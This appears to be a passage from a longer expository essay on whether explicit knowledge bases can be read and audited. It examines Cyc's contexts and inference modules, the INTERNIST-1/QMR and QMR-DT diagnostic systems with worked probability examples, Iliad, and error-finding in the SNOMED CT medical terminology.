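Conesa, Storey and Sugumaran studied the usability of ResearchCyc, a version of Cyc that Cycorp made available to academics, and found its hierarchy of microtheories hard to follow. Their 2010 paper, which Liu quotes at some length, reports that every microtheory was listed directly below the topmost one, even if it also lay below it indirectly through several others. The clothing microtheory, for example, came under one about artefacts, which came under one about the vocabulary for artefacts, which came under the top,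 but the clothing microtheory also had a direct link to the top. Anyone who wanted to see the real structure had to reconstruct it by hand, and made mistakes. Even a trained ontologist (a person whose job is to write such assertions) who knew Cyc well could take several minutes to choose the right microtheory for a new assertion.

This is one of the few direct observations by people outside Cycorp of what it was like to read Cyc. The difficulty was knowing which context an assertion was in. The context determines when the engine will use the assertion, and a reader cannot tell it from the assertion's wording. A tool could have fixed some of the trouble by hiding the redundant links, but people would still have had to choose correctly among 20,000 contexts.

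### What follows and what Cyc finds

In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) recalls that Lenat at first seemed to see finding correct inferences as the main problem. With a million assertions, a program that tries every combination will not finish in any useful time, and a logic as rich as CycL makes this worse. Lenat kept the rich language and gave up completeness, the guarantee that the engine will find everything that follows from the assertions.

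The team's solution was to represent knowledge at two levels. At the epistemological level, authors use CycL to state what is true. At the heuristic level, Cyc stores the same knowledge in other forms that particular programs can process quickly. A component called the canonicalizer translates assertions from the first level to the second, often producing several versions of the same assertion for different programs.

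Suppose Rex is a poodle, every poodle is a dog, and nothing is both a dog and a cat. Someone asks whether Rex is a cat. A general theorem prover, a program that can in principle apply any rule to any fact, would treat the rule about dogs and cats as one of millions to try. A specialised module can answer only this kind of question, but it does so almost instantly. It stores the categories as a tree and the incompatible pairs as a list. It climbs the tree from Rex to poodle to dog, checking at each step whether the list pairs that category with cat. After two steps it finds the pair of dog and cat, so Rex is not a cat.

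According to Liu's sources, Cyc had two such special representations in 1986, 20 by 1990 and eventually more than 1,100, each with its own inference program. These programs work on a question together by posting partial results in a shared place, and any program that can use a result continues from it. Other programs choose which inference programs to try. When none of the specialised programs worked, Cyc could fall back on its general theorem prover, but by 2007 the staff had noticed that the system was faster with the prover switched off. They switched it off for good in 2010.

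Reading the assertions is not enough to predict Cyc's answers. The assertions alone determine what is entailed, but the answer Cyc gives also depends on which modules exist, which of them the choosing programs try, and how long the user is prepared to wait. Each question has more than 150 adjustable settings, including a time limit and a maximum number of steps, although the staff found in 2007 that six standard combinations were enough for nearly all the questions they tested. If Cyc fails to conclude something, the necessary assertions may be missing, no module may be able to combine them, or a module may have needed more time.

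In a monotonic system, this problem would be limited to missing answers, because more time can add conclusions but never overturn them. With default assertions, more time can also reverse an answer. Suppose Cyc holds that birds can fly by default and that penguins cannot. Establishing that Pingu is a bird is easy, but establishing that he is a penguin may take a long chain of reasoning through several microtheories. If the engine runs out of time before it completes the chain, it has one argument that Pingu can fly and none that he can't, so it answers that he can. With a longer time limit, it answers that he can't. A person who has read every relevant assertion and correctly worked out what follows from them would therefore fail to predict the engine's answer under the shorter limit.

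To guard against opaque programs, Lenat and Feigenbaum held that builders may compile knowledge into obscure code for speed but should always keep an explicit version as well. Rex's module meets this condition, since anyone can check its answer against the lines about poodles, dogs and cats. However, the explicit version does not let a person predict whether the module will find the answer.

A reader would have to study the modules and the programs that choose between them to predict that. Cycorp treats the details as a trade secret, and Liu found only two short descriptions of how the modules are coordinated.

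### Outsiders

In 2015 the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, both sympathetic to explicit knowledge, reviewed what was publicly known about Cyc. Liu quotes their complaint that an outsider could hardly tell what the project had achieved. No one had published a systematic evaluation of its contents or limits. Several organisations had evaluated it but kept the results private. Davis and Marcus could not say how much of Cyc dealt with common sense and how much with special applications such as medical records. In 2023 Marcus and Lenat co-wrote the paper that recommends Cyc as a model for trustworthy AI.

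Liu searched the literature for English sentences that Cycorp had shown being translated into CycL and found only four. One, about a girl on a white lounge chair, comes from a report by the computer scientist Vaughan Pratt, who visited the project in 1994.

Outsiders could once inspect parts of the knowledge base. Cycorp released a subset called OpenCyc in 2001, issued the last version in 2012 and withdrew OpenCyc in 2017, saying that people were mistaking the subset for Cyc itself. ResearchCyc ended around 2019. In between, most of the public documentation disappeared from the web. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), which largely shares Lenat and Marcus's doubts about language models, suggests that Cyc had little influence on AI research possibly because it was a closed system.

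Readability is useful for auditing only if auditors are allowed to read the knowledge base, and Cycorp had ordinary commercial reasons not to allow it. An AI developer with a valuable explicit knowledge base might well have the same reasons. This doesn't bear on whether explicit assertions are readable in principle, since a company could publish every line.

### Auditing the arguments

Cycorp's best case for readability is the one that Lenat and Marcus make, that people can audit the step-by-step argument behind any conclusion. CycL supports this, because a record of who entered an assertion is itself an assertion. For conclusions that Cyc does reach, it is a strong argument. However obscure the search was, its result is a chain of lines, and checking a chain is much easier than finding one. (Whether people can use such chains to locate a wrong assertion is a matter for experiments on debugging.)

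Most of the evidence on how this worked in practice comes from a few applications. From about 2007 the Cleveland Clinic used Cyc to answer researchers' questions about heart patients. A researcher typed a request in restricted English, Cyc displayed possible interpretations as fragments of CycL, and the researcher clicked on the ones that fitted. Cyc then assembled the formal query, searched the clinic's records and showed the reasoning behind its answers. The clicking step is a sensible safeguard because it lets the researcher catch a misreading before Cyc runs the query.

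MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a similar plan by Lucid, a company set up to sell Cyc. Doctors would ask for, say, patients with bacteria after a particular heart operation, and get a list of candidates for a clinical study with a clear chain of reasoning for each. A doctor can check the reasoning against a patient's records and reject a bad match, but there is no reasoning to check for a patient whom Cyc has wrongly left out. If the list is long enough to fill the study, nobody has much reason to look for the others. This may matter little for a study if the missing patients don't differ systematically from the rest, but it would matter a great deal if a hospital used the same method to find patients who needed a warning about a drug.

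Lenat said in a 2019 presentation that the clinic's project had required 120,000 new assertions, about 0.5 per cent of the knowledge base, and that about 95 per cent of the assertions Cyc used to answer the clinic's questions were already there. He offered this as evidence that general knowledge is reusable, and it does support that claim. But an auditor who carefully reviewed all 120,000 new assertions would have covered only about one in twenty of those Cyc used. The rest came from a much larger body of older material that other authors had written for other purposes and that their successors could still edit. The auditor could instead read only the assertions used in the arguments Cyc displayed, but would have to wait for questions and examine the answers, and would miss whatever Cyc failed to find.

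Cyc also held knowledge that its users could not easily check against reality. By 2008, the knowledge base Cycorp built for the US government's efforts against terrorism covered more than 2,000 people, 700 groups and 6,500 attacks in over 200,000 assertions. An intelligence specialist with a little training could add up to 100 assertions an hour. The system displayed a logical argument with each answer, but the argument would look just as good if the specialist had wrongly entered that a man belonged to a group.

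The sceptical evidence from inside the company is weak. Liu quotes internet forum comments from people who said they had worked at Cycorp. One wrote that much of what Cyc produced for clients came from algorithms that staff had built by hand in the inference engine or the ontology, often in a hurry before a demonstration. According to the same comments, Lenat was sometimes confused about why a task was hard, because he believed that Cyc derived such answers from general principles. The comments also describe days spent scrolling through entire systems that did the same job, written 20 years apart, with nothing to show which still worked.

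The comments are anonymous and, as Liu admits, unverified. Some of the same former staff also praised the company for solving hard problems in large-scale inference. The comments are at least consistent with what Cycorp has published, since an architecture with more than 1,100 special modules gives programmers working to a deadline many places to add shortcuts. If the comments are accurate, some steps in Cyc's displayed arguments show little more than that a module returned a particular result, and the person who knew Cyc best could not reliably predict what it would do.

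## Could doctors follow a diagnostic network with 40,000 links?

Tiredness, fever and weight loss each fit many diseases, and a doctor has to judge what they add up to in one patient. Doctors seldom do this by working through a chain of assertions like the ones Cyc displays. From the 1970s, researchers tried to record doctors' diagnostic knowledge explicitly, as thousands of short statements about how closely each finding goes with each disease. A finding is anything a doctor might note about a patient, such as a symptom, past illness, physical sign or test result. Any doctor can read one of these statements, but a program's diagnosis depends on how it combines hundreds of them.

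### One doctor's knowledge

In the early 1970s Jack Myers, who had just stepped down as chairman of medicine at the University of Pittsburgh, began trying to put his diagnostic skill into a computer program. Randolph Miller, who joined the project as a medical student in 1973, writes in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (2010) that Myers had a photographic memory and that the best clinicians brought him their hardest cases. Harry Pople, the project's computer scientist, listened to Myers think aloud while solving cases and tried to program what he heard.

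The first program reasoned from causes, following the disturbances that a disease sets off in the body. The group gave it up after a year because its running time grew exponentially with the number of findings. At Myers's suggestion they replaced it with a much simpler list of findings for each disease, with a few numbers beside each finding. This became INTERNIST-1. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) reports that the program covered over 500 diseases and about 3,550 findings and had taken 15 person-years of work.

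Myers allowed a finding into a disease's list only if two separate groups of researchers had seen it in their own patients. A contributor typically read 50 to 250 journal articles and spent two to four weeks on one disease. Myers also refused to adjust the lists to make the program do better on test cases. Because of these policies, a reviewer can compare any line with the medical literature without knowing how the program uses it. Reviewers could not check MYCIN's rules this way, because those rules mixed medical facts with instructions about what to do next.

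In the mid-1980s the project split. Pople wanted to record how severe each illness was, how it developed over time and where in the body it occurred. Myers had already put about ten years into the existing lists, and said he did not have another person-century left in his lifetime. He and Miller kept the lists as they were and built a version for personal computers called Quick Medical Reference, or QMR, which covered over 600 diseases by 1989. Miller estimates that the knowledge base took about 50 person-years in total.

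### What one line records

Each line links a finding to a disease and has two numbers. The first, the evoking strength, rates from 0 to 5 how strongly the finding should make a doctor consider the disease. The second, the frequency, rates from 1 to 5 how often patients with the disease have the finding. The list for alcoholic hepatitis gives jaundice a 1 and a 3, meaning that the disease is an unusual cause of jaundice but roughly half the people with the disease are jaundiced. Each finding also has an import, which rates from 1 to 5 how important it is to explain that finding in any patient.

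INTERNIST-1 turned these numbers into points. Suppose a patient has jaundice, tenderness over the liver and a biopsy that shows Mallory bodies, a kind of damage in liver cells. For alcoholic hepatitis, the evoking strengths of these findings are 1, 2 and 3, which give 4, 10 and 20 points. The program subtracts 15 points because the patient has no fever, which most people with the disease have. It subtracts another 10 because the patient has a finding of medium import that the disease does not explain. The score is 34 − 15 − 10 = 9.

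Anyone can check that sum by hand, but the score of 9 is useful only in comparison with the scores of all the other diseases. Once it has those, the program takes the top disease and works out which others compete with it. Two diseases compete if the findings that one leaves unexplained are all among the findings that the other leaves unexplained. If disease A fails to explain a rash and a cough, and disease B fails to explain only the rash, they compete. If A fails to explain only the rash and B only the cough, the program allows that the patient may have both. Adding a cough to the record can therefore change whether two diseases compete, even though nobody has edited the entries for either of them. The program then deals with the patient's problems one at a time and gives bonus points to diseases linked to those it has already concluded, so an early conclusion affects later ones.

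Miller and colleagues tested INTERNIST-1 on 19 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It did about as well as the hospital doctors who had treated the patients and worse than the experts who had discussed the cases in print. Its builders concluded that it was not reliable enough for clinical use, and they listed its inability to explain its "thinking" among the problems to fix. Each score was simple arithmetic on readable numbers, but the builders, who had written both the arithmetic and the numbers, evidently did not consider that enough of an explanation.

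### The same lines as probabilities

Around 1990 a group at Stanford, with a colleague at Pittsburgh, rebuilt the knowledge base on probability theory as QMR-DT ("DT" stands for "decision theoretic"). Shwe, Middleton and colleagues (1991) argue in *Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base* that this makes the system's assumptions explicit. Anyone who knows probability can understand a 14 per cent chance of a disease, whereas INTERNIST-1's points had no meaning outside the program.

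QMR-DT is a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities in which arrows run from each quantity to those it directly influences, and numbers give the strength of each influence. The upper layer contains 534 diseases and the lower layer contains 4,040 findings. The 40,740 arrows run from diseases to findings, an average of 76 findings per disease and ten diseases per finding. Every disease has a prior, its probability given only the patient's age and sex. The researchers took most of the priors from the records of about 192,000 patients who left American hospitals in 1984.

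Each arrow has a strength, the chance that the disease would produce the finding if the patient had no other disease. To get the strengths, the researchers asked Miller what range of probabilities each of the old frequency numbers stood for, and took the midpoints, which were 0.025, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.985. All 40,740 arrows have one of these five strengths, so a doctor who has learned them can easily read any single arrow.

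The researchers made four simplifying assumptions and gave cases where each one fails:

- They treated diseases as independent of one another, although a narrowed aortic valve makes heart failure much more likely.
- They treated findings as independent once the patient's diseases are known. An overactive parathyroid gland is an exception, because it raises the calcium in the blood, which causes both muscle weakness and constipation. A constipated patient with this disease is therefore more likely than others with it to have weak muscles.
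- They made every disease and finding either present or absent, so mild and severe cirrhosis are the same.
- They assumed that diseases cause a shared finding by separate routes. Parathyroid disease and myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, both weaken muscles by raising calcium, so for them the assumption is wrong.

The researchers deserve great credit for being able to list the assumptions. But the list does not show how much any of them matters, which the researchers planned to find out by experiment.

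Findings from a patient's history also cause problems. The network has an arrow from heart attack to a history of smoking because many heart attack patients have smoked. But arrows in the network stand for causes, so this one means that heart attacks cause smoking. A reviewer who checked the link against the literature would approve it unless they knew what the arrows mean.

The fourth assumption leads to a formula called the noisy-OR. A finding is absent only if every possible cause has failed to produce it, and if the causes act separately, the chances of failure multiply:

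P(finding absent) = (1 − leak) × (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × …

Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the strengths for the diseases the patient has. The leak is the chance that the finding appears when the patient has none of the diseases linked to it, for example because of a false-positive test or a disease missing from the knowledge base. Without the formula, a network would need a separate probability for every combination of diseases, which comes to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, numbers for a finding with ten possible causes. With the formula, it needs only ten strengths and a leak.

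### Two diseases and one finding

A small example shows how hard it is to predict the network's conclusions from its arrows. Suppose two diseases can cause a finding that has a leak of 0.01. The first disease has a prior of 0.01 and a strength of 0.3, and the second has a prior of 0.02 and a strength of 0.5. A patient can have neither disease, only the first, only the second, or both.

| Patient has | Chance beforehand | Chance of the finding | Product |
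|---|---|---|---|
| Neither disease | 0.9702 | 0.01 | 0.00970 |
| Only the first | 0.0098 | 0.307 | 0.00301 |
| Only the second | 0.0198 | 0.505 | 0.01000 |
| Both | 0.0002 | 0.6535 | 0.00013 |

The formula gives the third column. For example, when a patient has both diseases, the finding is absent with probability 0.99 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.3465, so it is present with probability 0.6535. The products add up to 0.02284, the overall chance of seeing the finding.

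Now a doctor observes the finding. The two rows that include the first disease add up to 0.00314, so the chance of that disease rises from 1 per cent to 0.00314 / 0.02284, or about 14 per cent. Then another test confirms the second disease. Only the last two rows are still possible, and the chance of the first disease falls to 0.00013 / 0.01013, or about 1.3 per cent. It is almost back where it started because the second disease already accounts for the finding. This effect is called explaining away.

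The arrow from the first disease had a strength of 0.3 throughout, and the test that lowered the disease's probability from 14 per cent to 1.3 per cent may have had no link to that disease. If the leak had been 0.05 instead of 0.01, the finding would have raised the first disease's probability only to about 5 per cent. To know how an arrow will affect the diagnosis of a given patient, a doctor has to know the other arrows into the same finding, the leak, the priors, and the evidence for and against each competing disease.

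Absent findings are much easier to interpret, because a doctor can read their effect directly off the arrow. If the patient does not have the finding, the formula multiplies the odds of the first disease by 0.7, regardless of the leak and whether or not the patient has the second disease.

A doctor need not consider all 40,740 arrows, because only recorded findings affect the result. The patients in the 1991 evaluation had on average 18 findings present and 20 known to be absent. At ten arrows per finding, about 380 arrows bear directly on such a case, or roughly 1 per cent of the network. That is still far more interacting numbers than anyone can combine mentally.

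### Forty thousand imaginary patients

The table above had four rows because there were two diseases. With 534 diseases it would have 2⁵³⁴ rows. Shwe and colleagues calculated that a computer performing 100 billion multiplications a second would need more than 10¹⁴⁴ years to fill it in.

A faster exact method, called Quickscore, takes time that grows exponentially only with the number of findings present, because absent findings are easy to compute. A case with nine present findings took about a minute on a 1990 Macintosh. Each further one doubles the time, so the average evaluation case, with 18, would have taken over eight hours, and the one with 31 about eight years. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more findings in the same time.

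The researchers therefore estimated the probabilities by sampling. The program generates an imaginary patient by choosing at random whether the patient has each disease. It then calculates how probable the real patient's findings would be in the imaginary one, and adds that probability to an overall total and to a separate total for each disease the imaginary patient has. In the two-disease example, this probability is 0.01 for an imaginary patient with neither disease and 0.505 for one with only the second. After many trials, the first disease's total divided by the overall total comes close to 0.14.

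If the program used the real priors for its random choices, it would almost never try a rare disease. The rarest in QMR-DT has a prior of 2 in 100,000, so it would turn up less than once on average in the 40,000 trials the program ran for each case. The program instead began by favouring about 20 diseases that a quick, rough method suggested, and corrected the scores to compensate. Every few thousand trials, it shifted its choices towards the diseases that were scoring highly.

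Sampling makes explanation harder. The program ends with a tally of 40,000 simulated patients rather than a chain of lines like Cyc's, and no single step in the tally is right or wrong. A doctor could still find out which findings mattered by removing each one in turn and rerunning the case. In 1991 a run took 94 minutes on average, so doing this for 38 findings would have taken two and a half days, though it would be quick today.

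Another difficulty with that approach is that results vary by chance. If removing a finding shifts a diagnosis slightly, the finding may be responsible, or the second run may just have drawn different imaginary patients. In the second part of the same study, Middleton, Shwe and colleagues (1991) ran each evaluation case twice and compared the probabilities of the ten leading diseases. The two runs mostly agreed, with an overall correlation of 0.93, but for one patient with a heart attack it was only 0.61. On harder cases, where patients often had several diseases, many pairs of runs did not agree closely until the researchers improved the method. The method also gave no estimate of its own error.

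### How good were the diagnoses?

For the evaluation, Middleton and colleagues used cases written for the continuing education of doctors. They received 62 and discarded 21 because the correct diagnosis was missing from one of the knowledge bases, and three more because the patient had several diseases. They used 15 of the remaining 38 during development and kept 23 for the test. For each case they recorded where the correct disease ranked in the program's list. They also tested versions of QMR-DT with particular parts simplified.

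| Correct disease ranked | QMR | QMR-DT | One disease at a time | Equal priors | Equal leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11 | 12 | 13 | 10 | 12 |
| In the top 5 | 21 | 18 | 20 | 18 | 14 |
| In the top 10 | 21 | 20 | 22 | 20 | 16 |
| In the top 20 | 22 | 20 | 23 | 21 | 16 |

The difference between QMR and QMR-DT was not statistically significant, though a test of 23 cases could detect only a large difference. QMR was also at a disadvantage because its builders meant doctors to use it interactively, but the researchers entered all the findings at once and took its first list. The version that assumed each patient had exactly one disease did slightly better than the full network, which is unsurprising because every patient in the test had exactly one.

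The last two columns bear more directly on readability. Giving every disease the same prior did little harm, but giving every finding the same tiny leak did a lot. A spasm of the oesophagus ranked fourth with the researchers' own leaks and 445th with equal leaks. The researchers note that a different common value might have done less damage. Still, the leaks mattered more in this test than the disease statistics, and a doctor would find them the hardest numbers to check, because no textbook gives the chance of a finding in someone who has none of the diseases in a particular knowledge base. The researchers had derived all 4,040 leaks from the import numbers, using a formula based on one colleague's judgements about 44 findings.

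Testing also exposed a serious error. The program gave a man with primary aldosteronism, a disorder of the adrenal glands, a zero probability of having the disease. The hospital statistics listed 3,000 patients with the disorder, 3,000 of them women, and too few men to report. The researchers' procedure subtracted the number of women from the total and set the prior probability for men to zero, which no evidence can raise. They debugged this easily and replaced the zero with an estimate. But they found the error only because one of the test cases was a man with this disease.

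Another failure took more medical knowledge to trace. *A Probabilistic Reformulation of the Quick Medical Reference System* (Shwe, Middleton and colleagues, 1990) describes a patient whose thyroid cancer came 57th in QMR-DT's list. The patient had a raised level of a thyroid hormone. Thyroid cancer does not cause that, but inflammation of the thyroid does, so the network favoured inflammation. The patient was also taking oral contraceptives, which raise the hormone level, but the network had no way to represent that one finding could account for another. QMR lacked this connection too, but still ranked the cancer second because its penalty for one unexplained finding was small compared with the other evidence. The researchers had to notice that a link was missing, since none of the existing links was wrong, and they did so in a case where they already knew the answer. They did not report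 adding the link and running the case again.

In 1993, Heckerman and Shwe, in *Diagnosis of Multiple Faults*, tested QMR-DT on 20 much harder cases from the *American Journal of Medicine*, in which an autopsy had established the diagnosis. QMR-DT ranked three of the correct diagnoses 74th, 116th and 212th. Heckerman and Shwe caution that the autopsy result was not always the most probable diagnosis given what the doctors knew at the time.

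They also compared the network with a model that would be much easier to read. It uses the same medical numbers but considers each disease separately, so diseases do not compete to explain a finding. A doctor could work out a disease's probability in this model by going down that disease's list. In the first case, a patient with four diseases, the model gave 43 of its top 50 diseases a probability above one half. The noisy-OR network did so for five. Explaining away makes the arrows hard to interpret one at a time, but these results suggest that a diagnostic program needs it.

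### Iliad

Iliad, a system of similar scope built at the University of Utah, covered 2,300 diseases and intermediate diagnoses and 9,000 findings. It considered each disease more or less separately, with some additions for related findings, and tended to be overconfident. Li, Haug and Warner wrote a program to convert it into a Bayesian network, described in *Automated Transformation of Probabilistic Knowledge for a Medical Diagnostic System* (1994). The result had 11,406 nodes in as many as 36 layers, and some findings had 62 possible causes. Without the noisy-OR formula, one such finding would need more than four billion billion probabilities.

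The extra layers let Iliad represent states between a disease and its symptoms, such as raised calcium, which brings the network closer to how doctors describe illness. They can also make the path from a disease to a finding very long. Li and colleagues wanted sounder probabilities and did not test whether doctors could follow the result.

The conversion revealed that some probabilities in the old knowledge base did not fit the patients they were meant to describe, partly because Iliad's developers had adjusted them until the old reasoning method gave good answers. A doctor would naturally read such a number as the share of patients with a disease who have a certain finding, but it was partly a setting for the program. The error had no obvious effect as long as the program stayed the same. The group began replacing the doubtful numbers with estimates from a hospital database. Myers had guarded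 against this problem by refusing to tune his lists.

### Textbook or oracle

According to Shwe and colleagues, QMR's developers intended it for three uses. Doctors could use it as an electronic textbook, to look up the findings of a disease or the diseases linked to a finding. They could use it as a kind of spreadsheet, to see how groups of diseases and findings might occur together. They could also use it as a consultant that could suggest diagnoses for a patient or criticise their own.

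In the first use, a doctor needs only local readability, because the program displays the lines and the doctor does the reasoning. Global readability starts to matter in the third use, where the program combines the lines itself. Its builders did not want doctors simply to accept the answer. Miller and a colleague titled a 1990 paper *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*. In QMR, the doctor and the program were supposed to take turns, with the program asking for further findings. A doctor who goes through a case this way can see how the list changes with each answer, and may notice if one finding has too much influence.

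A list that ranks diseases by probability also leaves out the consequences of treating or not treating them, which doctors need to know. *Problem Formulation as the Reduction of a Decision Model* describes a patient with a 1 per cent chance of syphilis. A program that reports only the most likely diseases would probably not mention syphilis. But penicillin has few side effects and untreated syphilis is very serious, so a doctor should still consider the disease. Heckerman and Horvitz, who wrote the paper, proposed adding treatments and their consequences to QMR-DT, which would have made its advice more useful and given doctors another set of numbers to check.

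There is some evidence that QMR's consultations were good. Shwe and colleagues mention a study in which it did better than the hospital team on difficult cases as they came in. The evaluations of 1982, 1991 and 1993 all compared diagnoses with the correct ones. None tested doctors' understanding by asking them to predict what the program would conclude, find a faulty line, or decide from an explanation whether a diagnosis was sound. Middleton and colleagues suggested a later study of how the program's list affected doctors' beliefs and the tests they ordered, but that would have measured the program's influence on doctors rather than their understanding of it.

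Computing time was also a practical obstacle. Li and colleagues did not expect any method to produce answers fast enough for a doctor waiting at a screen. They thought a hospital's computers would more likely run the network in the background as test results arrived. Faster machines have since made computing time much less of a problem.

The knowledge was easier to keep up to date than one might expect. Miller estimates that the known findings of a typical disease change by 1 to 3 per cent a year, which would be roughly 400 to 1,200 links in a network of QMR-DT's size. By comparison, half of XCON's rules changed every year. By 2010 Miller was writing about the project as history, and he advised doctors and the public to use computer diagnosis only as an aid to a clinician's judgement. Hospitals do use explicit medical knowledge on a large scale in terminologies such as SNOMED CT, which define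 and classify diseases but leave doctors to weigh the evidence for a diagnosis.

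## How are errors found in SNOMED CT, a very large medical terminology?

SNOMED CT (Systematized Nomenclature of Medicine, Clinical Terms) is a collection of coded medical concepts, such as diseases, operations, body parts and drugs, with formal statements of how they relate. A heart attack has the code 22298006, and a doctor can find it under "heart attack", "MI" or "myocardial infarction" (*Biomedical Ontologies to Guide AI Development in Radiology*). Someone can later search the records for a general concept, such as heart disease, and find every patient whose recorded concept falls under it.

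SNOMED CT has more than 360,000 concepts, according to *Dissecting Neuro-Symbolic Quality Assurance for Synthetic Oncology Data Generation* (2026). It descends from a list that American pathologists published in 1965, and an international body now maintains it and publishes a new edition every month. It is the accepted US standard for health language and is used in more than 80 countries. *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy* reports that the world's largest network for research on patient records has made it the standard terminology for diagnoses and maps codes from other systems to it. A mistake in SNOMED CT can therefore affect research on patients whose hospitals have never used it.

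The main question SNOMED CT has to answer is whether one concept is a kind of another.

### One concept and its place

Bodenreider, Smith and colleagues (2007), in *Investigating subsumption in SNOMED CT*, use viral meningitis as an example. Its entry gives a virus as the causative agent, the meninges (the membranes around the brain and spinal cord) as the site, and inflammation as the kind of damage. Four more fields, including onset and severity, hold details that a doctor can add for a particular patient. Without those, the definition in description-logic notation is roughly:

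ViralMeningitis ≡ Disease ⊓ ∃agent.Virus ⊓ ∃site.Meninges ⊓ ∃damage.Inflammation

The second part, ∃agent.Virus, means "has some causative agent that is a virus", and ⊓ means "and". The definition an author writes is called the stated definition. A program called a classifier uses all the stated definitions to compute which concepts fall under which others, and most users see only the resulting hierarchy.

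To place viral meningitis, the classifier compares its conditions with those of other concepts. Infective meningitis has the same site and the same kind of damage, but its agent can be any infectious agent. Viruses fall under infectious agents, so viral meningitis meets all of these conditions and the classifier puts it under infective meningitis. In the January 2004 edition it also had a second parent, viral infections of the central nervous system, presumably because the terminology counted the meninges as part of the central nervous system. A doctor can read the definition in a few seconds, but predicting the disease's place in the hierarchy requires knowing what other authors wrote about viruses and the meninges.

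The sign ≡ means that the conditions are sufficient, so any disease that meets them is viral meningitis. Many concepts, called primitive, have only necessary conditions. The classifier cannot work out that something falls under a primitive concept unless an author has linked it there, directly or through other concepts. Bodenreider and colleagues compared some 378,000 pairs of parent and child concepts and found no recorded difference between the two in 51 per cent of them. The share was 24 per cent for disorders and 100 per cent for organisms and substances. For organisms and substances, the hierarchy is what people entered, and the classifier has almost nothing to check it against.

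### How one faulty pattern spreads

In the best-known audit, *Getting the foot out of the pelvis* (2011), Rector, Brandt and Schneider examined the hierarchies around the concepts in a published list of common medical problems. They wanted to use SNOMED CT in two practical projects. SNOMED CT classified diabetes as a disease of the abdomen and placed the arteries of the foot in the abdomen. It did not classify a heart attack as ischaemic heart disease (disease caused by a poor blood supply to the heart), although a heart attack is a standard example. A search for abdominal disease would have returned patients with diabetes, and a search for ischaemic heart disease could have missed patients with heart attacks.

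Most of the problems were systematic, and some came from the way SNOMED CT represents anatomy. *SNOMED reaching its adolescence* (Schulz, Suntisrivaraporn and colleagues, 2008) explains the method using the femur, or thigh bone. A fracture of the neck of the femur should count as a femur fracture, but the neck is part of the femur, not a kind of femur, and the classifier groups concepts by kind. The terminology therefore has three concepts for the one bone: the entire femur, any part of the femur, and "femur structure", which covers both. A femur fracture is defined as a fracture of some femur structure. The neck is a femur structure, so the classifier puts a fracture of the neck under femur fractures.

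The method works only if authors always choose the right concept of the three. A fractured finger is an injury of the upper limb, but amputating a finger is not amputating the upper limb. If an author defines amputation of the upper limb with "upper limb structure" instead of "entire upper limb", the classifier will treat a finger amputation as an amputation of the upper limb. The names don't help authors choose, because according to Schulz and colleagues "kidney" was an allowed name both for the organ and for the concept that also covered its parts.

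One wrong decision about anatomy can cause many diseases to be misclassified. Suppose the terminology treats each branch of an artery as part of that artery. The foot's arteries branch from the aorta through several other arteries, and the aorta passes through the abdomen. Each link looks reasonable on its own, but together they put the foot's arteries in the abdomen and make every disease of those arteries an abdominal disease. Rector and colleagues name branches in anatomy as a section that needs systematic reformulation. Diabetes may have been classified as an abdominal disease for a simpler reason. It affects the whole body, but defining its site as the pancreas would be enough to put it in the abdomen, because the pancreas lies there.

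An editor who notices that diabetes has a wrong parent cannot fix it by deleting the link from the published hierarchy, because the classifier will derive it again from the same definitions. Adding a correction doesn't work either, because the logic is monotonic, meaning a new assertion cannot remove a conclusion, and SNOMED CT's version had no way to write "not". The editor could change the definition of one disease of the foot's arteries so that it no longer mentions an artery. That would remove the wrong parent, but it would also lose a correct fact, and all the other diseases of those arteries would stay where they were in the hierarchy. If a hospital patches its own copy, it may start counting patients differently from other hospitals, and Rector and colleagues warn that such local fixes make it harder to exchange data.

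They traced each anomaly to its source, corrected it there, reran the classifier, and checked that the intended conclusions, and no others, had changed. One repair usually fixed similar problems elsewhere, because the classifier carries corrections through the hierarchy just as it carries errors. They recommend checking a concept's ancestors first, since it has fewer ancestors than descendants, and keeping a set of tests to run after every major round of changes, as programmers do. They estimated that a small team could thoroughly check the list of common problems in under two years.

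This is a good result for debugging, but in many cases Rector and colleagues could identify and correct the root cause only by using a classifier. Other programs narrow the search further by listing the assertions behind an unwanted conclusion. The result is worse for prediction. Doctors can combine existing concepts to record something that has no code of its own, and the classifier determines where the combination belongs. Rector and colleagues doubted that software relying on this would behave predictably, and questioned whether doctors and researchers understood the implications of the codes they used.

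### Errors that pass the classifier

The classifier had processed all of these definitions without reporting an error. It can report only errors that show up in the logic, since it does not check definitions against medical knowledge. *Using the Abstraction Network in Complement to Description Logics for Quality Assurance* (Wei and Bodenreider, 2010) explains why the classifier missed two mistakes that experts had found in the part of SNOMED CT that covers specimens.

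In SNOMED CT, "specimen obtained by amputation" and "surgical excision sample" were siblings, both directly under "specimen". An expert judged that the first is a kind of the second, because an amputation is a kind of excision. The classifier could not infer this. An excision sample is defined as coming from an excision and the amputation specimen as coming from an amputation, but the procedure hierarchy also listed amputation and excision as siblings, so the two hierarchies were consistent with each other. When Wei and Bodenreider put amputation under excision in their own copy and reran the classifier, it moved the amputation specimen under "surgical excision sample" without any further change.

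The other mistake was a duplicate. "Leukocyte specimen" was listed as a kind of "white blood cell sample", although "leukocyte" is another name for a white blood cell. The white blood cell sample had sufficient conditions but the leukocyte specimen was primitive, so the classifier could infer that every leukocyte specimen is a white blood cell sample, but not the reverse. After Wei and Bodenreider marked the leukocyte specimen's conditions as sufficient too, the classifier inferred that the two concepts were equivalent. Until someone makes that change, a search for leukocyte specimens will miss any that a laboratory recorded as white blood cell samples.

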